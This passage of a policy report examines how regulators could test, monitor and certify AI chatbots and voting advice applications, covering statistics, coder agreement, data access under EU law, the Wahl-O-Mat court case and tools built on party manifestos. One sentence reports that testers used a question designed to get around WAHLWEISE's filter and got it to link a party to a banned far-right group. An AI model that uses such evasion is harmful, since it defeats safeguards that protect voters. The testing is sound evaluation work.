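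ITS Rio's comparison of March and May shows that a small test can establish little. The May report gives Claude a ranking rate of 55%. Eleven of the round's twelve questions concerned candidates, and 55% corresponds to 6 answers out of 11. The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 79%, so Claude's true rate on such questions could be less than a third or more than three quarters.

The reported rise in Claude's rate from 17% is therefore uncertain. No whole number of answers out of 11 gives 17%, but if the March figure came from 2 answers out of 12, its interval is about 5% to 45%, which overlaps with May's. A difference at least this large would appear about 9% of the time even if nothing had changed. DeepSeek's fall from 73% to 36%, or from 8 answers to 4, is even weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a change that large about 20% of the time. Among the seven chatbots, only Meta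 AI's jump from 0% to 100% is clearly too large to be due to chance.

Comparing many chatbots makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator applies the usual 5% standard to seven chatbots that have not changed, there is a 30% chance that at least one will seem to have changed. The regulator should therefore retest a chatbot that shows a surprising change before issuing an order.

### Classifying the answers

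Two coders should classify each answer independently, without knowing which chatbot wrote it. Their percentage agreement can be misleading when breaches are rare. If each coder marks 4 of 200 answers as recommendations, but never the same ones, they agree on 192 answers (96%) but disagree on every answer that either of them marked.

A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

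kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, each coder marks 2% of the answers, so they would agree by chance on about 96% of them (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98). Kappa is therefore about zero. If each coder instead marks 40 answers and 30 of these are marked by both, they agree on only 90% of all answers, but chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.69. Many researchers want a kappa of about 0.8, so even this guide would need clearer definitions. ITS Rio's May report gives no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how often its coders disagreed about what counted as ranking.

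A language model can classify thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors can distort the result. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of recommendations and wrongly flags 3% of other answers. If 2% of answers actually contain recommendations, it will flag about 4.7% (0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%), more than double the true rate. If people also classify a random sample of the answers, the regulator can estimate both error rates and use them to correct the figure to about 2% ((4.7 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3)). People should still check every answer that the regulator intends to use as evidence against a provider.

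The grader may also have a political leaning, or grade text that resembles its own more leniently. A simple check for political leaning is to swap the party names in an answer and grade it again. "Harbour looks right for you" and "Lantern looks right for you" should receive the same grade. Using graders from two companies also helps, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

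### Reporting the results and testing again

A useful report gives, for each chatbot, the number of breaches and runs, the interval, the dates and the model names. An average across chatbots is a poor basis for enforcement because no single provider controls it.

The regulator must also decide in advance what to do when a result is close to the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and 28 of 400 runs contain a recommendation. The measured rate is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 9.9%, so the chatbot may be just within the limit. This result justifies a warning and a larger test, but a penalty should require the whole interval to lie above the limit. Before publishing the results, the regulator should give the provider the failed answers and a few days to reply, since some may have been misclassified.

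Test results go out of date quickly. Meta replaced the model behind Meta AI between ITS Rio's first two rounds, and a provider can also change a chatbot's instructions or filters without telling anyone. The plan OpenAI filed in August 2026 describes safeguards for GPT-5.6, but its political bias results come from the earlier GPT-5 models.

A small daily test can show when a full one is needed. The regulator might ask the chatbot 20 questions a day and run the full test whenever at least four answers contain a recommendation. If the true rate stayed at 5%, this would cause a false alarm about once every two months. If a new model raised the rate to 30%, the daily test would detect the change on the first day about nine times out of ten. A law could also require providers to announce changes to their models during a campaign, but the daily test would still catch changes whose political effects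 the provider had missed.

### What measures of even-handedness leave out

Providers already run their own tests for political bias. OpenAI's uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, some of them emotionally charged. A language model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own
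- covering one side better than another
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

None of these faults is recommending or ranking candidates. The third comes closest, but it would probably cover only "I would vote for Orchard" and not "Orchard fits you best," which expresses no opinion of the chatbot's own. OpenAI's test can detect slanted answers about taxes or immigration, but a provider could do well on it and still break a rule on voting advice.

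OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of the ChatGPT answers it sampled from real use showed signs of political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, such as writing emails and code. If one answer in 1,000 concerned the choice of a candidate, almost a tenth of those answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%. The relevant figure is the failure rate among people who ask for voting advice. In the public version of the plan, OpenAI describes the expected results of its neutrality safeguards in words, without a target rate, and withholds the evidence of how well they work.

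Anthropic measures even-handedness with paired requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a tax and another for an essay against it, and uses a language model to grade the responses. The pairing makes unequal treatment easy to see. But each pair covers only two sides, so the method suits American politics better than an election with fifteen parties.

Borges, a doctoral student at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, instead put 22 political questions in five subject areas to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, and compared their answers with those of Brazilians in a national survey from the 2022 election. This method avoids judging Brazilian politics by a scale designed for English-speaking countries. It would show whether a model's answers differ from the electorate's on a subject such as crime. But a chatbot whose answers match the average voter's opinions can still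 advise individual voters badly, for instance by recommending the most popular candidate to everyone.

The order in which chatbots name candidates also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as newspaper coverage. If Brazilian newspapers put Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro almost as often as the chatbots did, the chatbots were following a convention. If newspapers did so only 60% of the time, a regulator would have good reason to investigate further.

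### Learning from conversations that testers cannot see

Tests show how a chatbot answers the regulator's questions, but not what voters ask or how often they get advice. A regulator can collect copies of adverts, and EU law requires the largest platforms to keep public repositories of them. But a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, and usually only the user and the provider can see it. Publishing the conversations would expose the political opinions that voters often reveal when they ask for advice.

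Some of the missing information could come from data donation, in which volunteers give researchers a copy of their chat history. EU data protection law entitles people to obtain their personal data, and ChatGPT has an export function. A program on the volunteer's computer can select the conversations about elections, remove names and show the volunteer what remains. It could also classify the chatbot's answers and send researchers only the categories, so that the text never leaves the computer.

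Donation produces small samples. If 4% of adults ask a chatbot for help deciding how to vote, 2,000 donors will include only about 80 who do. With 80 people, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and people are likely to leave out conversations that embarrass them.

Providers' logs cover far more conversations, but a government body should not read them, because a list of citizens who told ChatGPT that they opposed the government could be used to harm them. The provider could instead apply the regulator's coding guide to its own logs and hand over only totals: how many users asked for advice, how many were given the name of a party or candidate, and how often each party appeared. It should withhold any total based on only a few people, since such a total could identify someone in a small town.

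The regulator would still have to trust the provider's count, but it can check part of it. The logs include the regulator's own test conversations, and the regulator knows how many of those contained a recommendation. After the count, it can tell the provider which accounts it used and ask for the results for those accounts alone. If the tests contained 60 recommendations and the provider's program found only 20, the program missed two thirds of them.

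These totals would also make the tests more realistic. Suppose a chatbot recommends a party in 5% of runs with a plain request and 40% of runs in which the user describes their views. A test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 22.5%. If, according to the logs, 70% of voters who ask how to vote describe their views, the better estimate is 29.5% (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%).

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act provides two ways to obtain such data from the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission and the regulator in the provider's home country can demand data they need to monitor compliance. Approved researchers can request data to study risks to society, including to elections. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The provider can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the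 data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. A separate right to publicly accessible data is of little use here, because it doesn't cover private conversations.

For ChatGPT, these duties start in January 2027, and OpenAI may argue that they cover only answers that use web search. Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by requesting totals, or by analysing the conversations on a secure system that lets them export only checked results. Their requests go through the regulator in the provider's home country, which for OpenAI is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Approval can take months, so anyone who wants data on a particular campaign has to apply long before it begins.

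## Certification: whether a voting advice tool can be approved in advance

A test shows how a tool answered on the day of the test, but voters rely on the certificate later, when the tool or the parties may have changed. The certificate's designers therefore have to decide what it confirms, who issues it and when it expires. These decisions are manageable for a questionnaire such as StemWijzer, which has a published method and gives the same result for the same answers, but much harder for a general chatbot.

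### Standards for questionnaires

In May 2013, some 30 political scientists met in Lausanne to discuss VAAs. One outcome was the Lausanne Declaration, which Kamoen, Serdült and colleagues call the first and so far only attempt at a framework of quality standards for these tools. Its standards are minimal and voluntary. Four of the standards that VAA researchers have proposed are especially useful to a certifier:

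- The makers publish their method, including the formula.
- Anyone can check the recorded party positions against a source.
- The tool includes all the parties on the ballot.
- The makers disclose who funds the tool.

A certifier can check all four without deciding how anyone should vote. The evidence might resemble what is available for Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. Its publisher, the bpb, sends every party on the ballot the same letter with about 80 statements, then selects 38 of those statements. The bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply under Germany's freedom of information law, records that in August 2019 it also granted a request for the complete source code of that year's European election edition.

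Researchers can check the party positions too. LSE EUROPP's *How voting advice applications can be used to study the positions* (2021) reports that positions recorded by VAAs correlate strongly with those from the two most common alternative sources. Individual positions could still be wrong despite the strong correlation, so a certifier would have to check each one.

### The Cologne order against the Wahl-O-Mat

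The standard on including all parties led to a court case before the European election of May 2019. Forty-one parties were standing in Germany, but the Wahl-O-Mat let users compare their answers with only eight at a time. Volt Deutschland, a small party, argued that this violated its constitutional right to equal opportunity. The administrative court in Cologne agreed on 20 May, six days before the vote.

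Bäcker (2020), in *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*, explains the court's reasoning. Users had to pick their eight parties before they saw any match percentages, which put lesser-known parties at a disadvantage. Users could change their selection afterwards, but the court did not think this solved the problem. The bpb wanted to avoid producing a voting recommendation in the form of a table, but the court could not see why that required a limit of eight. The court was also unconvinced by the bpb's claim that it could not make the change in time, and added that equal opportunity would justify switching the tool off for a while.

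According to DW, the bpb switched the tool off, although Volt had wanted it improved rather than scrapped. DJV Bonn (2019), a local journalists' association, reports that the tool was offline for a few days before the two sides settled, and that future editions would cover all parties. In June 2019 the bpb confirmed that it had committed to the change and said the proceedings had cost about €4,800. It also explained that by "technically" impossible it had meant changing its educational concept, not the software.

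The same court had accepted the eight-party limit in 2011. Earlier editions of the Wahl-O-Mat were even more restrictive, including only parties that were in parliament or polling at least 3%. Two lawyers had advised the bpb that this was permissible. A certifier in those years could therefore have approved a design that a court later stopped. For this reason, a certificate should state both its date and the legal standard the certifier applied.

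### Why a transparent tool has no single right answer

Two VAAs can meet every standard and still give the same voter different advice. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) groups the research on design into four subjects: the choice and wording of statements, the method of placing parties, the formula, and the display of results. The Wahl-O-Mat case was about the display of results. The Dutch and German formulas have put different parties first for the same invented voter, and the choice of statements can also change which party comes first.

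StemWijzer's rule matched that voter with Harbour by four points to three. One of the five statements was about planting trees on the market square, which the voter and Harbour both wanted, while Orchard was neutral. If the editors had instead asked about longer library hours, which the voter and Orchard favour but Harbour doesn't, Orchard would have won by four points to three. The voter would have received different advice even though the voter's and the parties' views were the same.

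Editors can choose 38 statements from 80 in roughly 10²³ ways. Many of those selections would match a voter with firm views to the same party, but a voter who is nearly as close to one party as to another could easily get different results. A certifier can check that the editors covered the main issues and did not pick statements to help one side, but it can't identify a single correct selection.

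*Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* (2024), by Stockinger and colleagues, assessed several VAAs against the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. It notes that there is "no established ground truth for one's electoral choice." A VAA maker therefore can't check the tool's advice against a known correct vote, as a thermometer maker can check a reading against a reference temperature.

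However, researchers can measure how fragile a match is. Garzia and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts whether a candidate recommendation would remain stable when a user has skipped some questions. A certifier could require tools to show such an estimate. Voters would then see that Orchard was barely ahead of Harbour, which is more useful than seeing only that Orchard came first.

### Why a general chatbot is harder

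A general chatbot has no published formula for a certifier to inspect, so the certifier would have to test its answers. The German study by Atkinson and Saproza resembles such a test and shows how little one covers. They gave Gemini the voters' views as numbers, in files of 20 voters at a time, so passing would mainly show that a chatbot can handle a kind of question real voters don't ask.

A test of the chatbot's own political opinions would not be a good substitute. In *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and two DeepSeek models for their views on the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election. On average, the models' answers matched the Greens' by 79% and the far-right AfD's by 28%. Yet Gemini recommended the AfD too often in the later study. These were different models, so the results don't contradict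 each other, but they are a reason not to infer from a chatbot's opinions which parties its advice will favor.

A certificate for one exact version of a chatbot would also go out of date quickly, because providers replace their models and parties rewrite the websites that chatbots search.

### What a certificate could confirm

Some claims are suitable for certification even when the recommendation is not:

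| Claim | How to check it | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| Voting facts are correct | Compare answers with the election authority's information | After a new model or a change in the official information |
| Party positions are correct | Compare answers with positions the parties have confirmed | After a new model or a change in a party's position |
| Parties get equal treatment | Run profiles copied from each party and compare the match rates | After a new model, formula or set of statements |
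| No party pays for its results | Inspect contracts and accounts | After any new commercial agreement |
| The advice is right | No accepted check exists | Not applicable |

Of these claims, only the one about payment requires access to the company's books. A thousand test questions might show that a tool favours Orchard, but not whether Orchard paid for that treatment. Equal treatment could cover users as well as parties. Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini was slightly more likely to give older voters a worse match than the formula did, although age explained very little of the variation.

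Voters may take "certified" to mean that the advice is right, so it would be safer for the certificate to read: "On 3 March, version 2.1 reported party positions correctly in 392 of 400 checks. This certificate does not cover the tool's voting recommendation."

### The EU's procedure for high-risk tools

An AI voting guide such as Vote Finder, the invented newspaper chatbot, would be high-risk under the AI Act and would need a conformity assessment before launch. The name suggests outside approval, but for election tools the provider assesses itself. Annex VI of the Act sets out the procedure. The provider has to:

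- verify that its quality management system, meaning its internal rules for building and maintaining the product, meets the Act's requirements
- examine the technical documentation to determine whether the tool meets the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight
- verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after launch are consistent with that documentation

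The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. No outsider has to test Vote Finder first, so the mark does not mean that the tool has been independently checked. Authorities can demand the documents later and impose fines, which makes a false declaration risky.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the tool's intended purpose. If Vote Finder's documentation provides for weekly updates of party positions, a routine update needs no new assessment. An unplanned switch to another language model probably would, because it could affect accuracy. The newspaper would also need a new assessment if it turned a tool that only explained manifestos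 into one that matched voters with parties.

The difficult case is a change the newspaper doesn't know about. If the company that supplies the model updates it, Vote Finder may start matching voters differently. The newspaper could reduce this risk by renting a fixed version of the model and repeating its tests before moving to a new one.

Technical standards offer little help with these checks so far. The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, the subject of the first of the three checks. It can help a newspaper organise its testing, but it doesn't specify how accurate a voting guide must be.

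### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive, "positive with comments" or negative opinion on whether the company has met its duties. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it hasn't.

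These audits check a company's past conduct, so they don't approve a service in advance. The first audit must normally be complete within a year of when a service's additional duties start, so a report on ChatGPT may arrive after France's presidential election. The auditor would examine whether OpenAI had assessed and reduced the risks to elections, and could give a positive opinion without deciding whether any voter got good advice.

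Still, an audit has two advantages over self-assessment. The auditor who signs the opinion doesn't work for the provider, and the report covers a stated period, so it doesn't imply that the result is permanent. Erikson, who wants independent audits of voting advice, notes that California came close to requiring audits of AI models before its governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Chatbots restricted to party documents

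A narrower chatbot might be easier to certify. Wahl.Chat, the German tool based on party manifestos, found the relevant passages and gave them to a language model, which wrote the reply. TUM's *Wahl.chat* describes it as the work of five students using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot linked to its sources so users could check them. But it also drew on live information from the search service Perplexity, so it was not a closed system.

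Dormuth and colleagues tested Wahl.Chat before the 2025 election. They asked it for the positions of five parties on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, using two wordings, and compared the 380 answers with what the parties had told the Wahl-O-Mat. About 25% differed. Most of these errors involved neutrality, such as reporting a party as neutral when it had taken a side. About 21 answers (5.5%) gave the opposite of the party's position.

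One of the reversals concerned new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels. The FDP had told the Wahl-O-Mat that these should remain legal, but Wahl.Chat found that the party favoured climate-friendly technology and inferred that it might oppose them. The chatbot also reported that the AfD opposed facial recognition at railway stations under one wording and supported it under the other.

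These errors could change a match considerably. At the average error rates, a 38-statement comparison would contain about two reversed positions and seven smaller errors for each party. Under the Wahl-O-Mat's formula, a reversal can lower a party's score by two points and a smaller error by one. If every error lowered the same party's score, that party would lose 11 of a possible 76 points, or about 14 percentage points. In practice some errors would cancel out, but parties next to each other in the ranking are often separated by far less.

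WAHLWEISE, a similar tool built on Meta's Llama model, did worse. Its answers differed from the parties' own in 54% of cases, though this includes cases in which the tool gave no position, because the testers counted refusals and "not enough context" as neutral. But it also found no clear position from the SPD on military aid to Ukraine, which the party's programme explicitly supported. The testers also used a question designed to get around its filter, and got it to name the liberal FDP as the party closest to a banned far-right group. Its website promised users that they could be sure of voting for "the party that truly represents your interests," which no certifier could confirm.

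Some of the differences may come from the documents rather than the model. Martin Schiele, one of WAHLWEISE's makers, told heise online's *Electorally* that his team did not always find a concrete answer to the Wahl-O-Mat's questions in the manifestos. A manifesto may not cover a subject on which the party answered the Wahl-O-Mat directly. A tool limited to manifestos should then reply that it found no position. In the heating example, the tool went wrong by guessing from the party's general outlook.

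Models seem to work better when they are given party positions that somebody has already checked. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024) tested how well two openly published models could predict party positions in the European election. The larger model was right 82% of the time on average, and information curated by experts improved the results significantly. The models are old, but this test and the German one both suggest that the quality of the party data matters as much as the model.

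The easiest design to certify would therefore combine a database of positions confirmed by the parties with a fixed formula. The language model would turn the voter's remarks into answers to policy statements and show them to the voter for correction. Ordinary software would then calculate the voter's match with each party. A certifier could check the data and the formula exactly, and would need statistical tests only for the conversation.

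A tool can restrict the model further by using it only to explain the questionnaire. Garzia and colleagues report three experiments in which voting advice applications with built-in chatbots confused users less than standard ones, regardless of how much the users knew about politics. This design keeps much of a chatbot's benefit, while the questionnaire still produces the match.

Even a restricted tool can change quickly. Dormuth and colleagues finished their main test of Wahl.Chat by 11 February 2025, but when they repeated some questions between 18 and 21 February, they could not reproduce all the results. A certificate issued after the first test might have been out of date before the election on 23 February. Dormuth and colleagues conclude that AI voting tools need rigorous certification, but their experience suggests that one examination before launch would not be enough.

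### Who should certify

A government has an interest in the certification decision because the tool compares its parties with their rivals. A ministry could delay certifying a tool that matched too many voters with the opposition, or demand changes to statements about the government's record. A board drawn from all the parties in parliament would reduce this risk, but such a board already supervises the bpb, and Volt still had to sue. Established parties have little reason to protect a newcomer that might take their votes.

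Academic experts are more independent of the government but may have ties to the tools. A research team at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf helps develop the Wahl-O-Mat and regretted the Cologne order, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf*. The team's expertise would help a certifier, but the team should not judge the Wahl-O-Mat or a competitor. Commercial auditors have a different conflict of interest if the provider chooses and pays them.

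Dividing the work would limit each of these problems. Parliament could write the minimum criteria into law, and the election authority could supply the voting facts and the list of parties. Accredited universities or auditors, assigned by lot and paid from a common fund, could then run the tests and publish the results. Any party that a tool left out should be able to get a court decision within days, as Volt did.

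The certificate should also be voluntary. In the United States, a law that barred a tool from advising voters until an official approved it would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has found it unlawful, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. European law leaves more room for a licence, but a licence would still let the authorities decide who may advise voters. A voluntary certificate would not give them that power, and it can still be useful. For example, a law that requires chatbots to refer voters to VAAs could limit that duty to certified VAAs.

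A certifier would have little time to check a finished tool, because the tool can't include final party positions until the parties provide them. The 2025 Wahl-O-Mat opened on 6 February, 17 days before the election. A certifier could approve the method, code and funding months earlier and check only the party data in the last weeks. If the tool used a language model, the certifier would also have to repeat a small test every day until the polls closed, and suspend the certificate if the results got worse.
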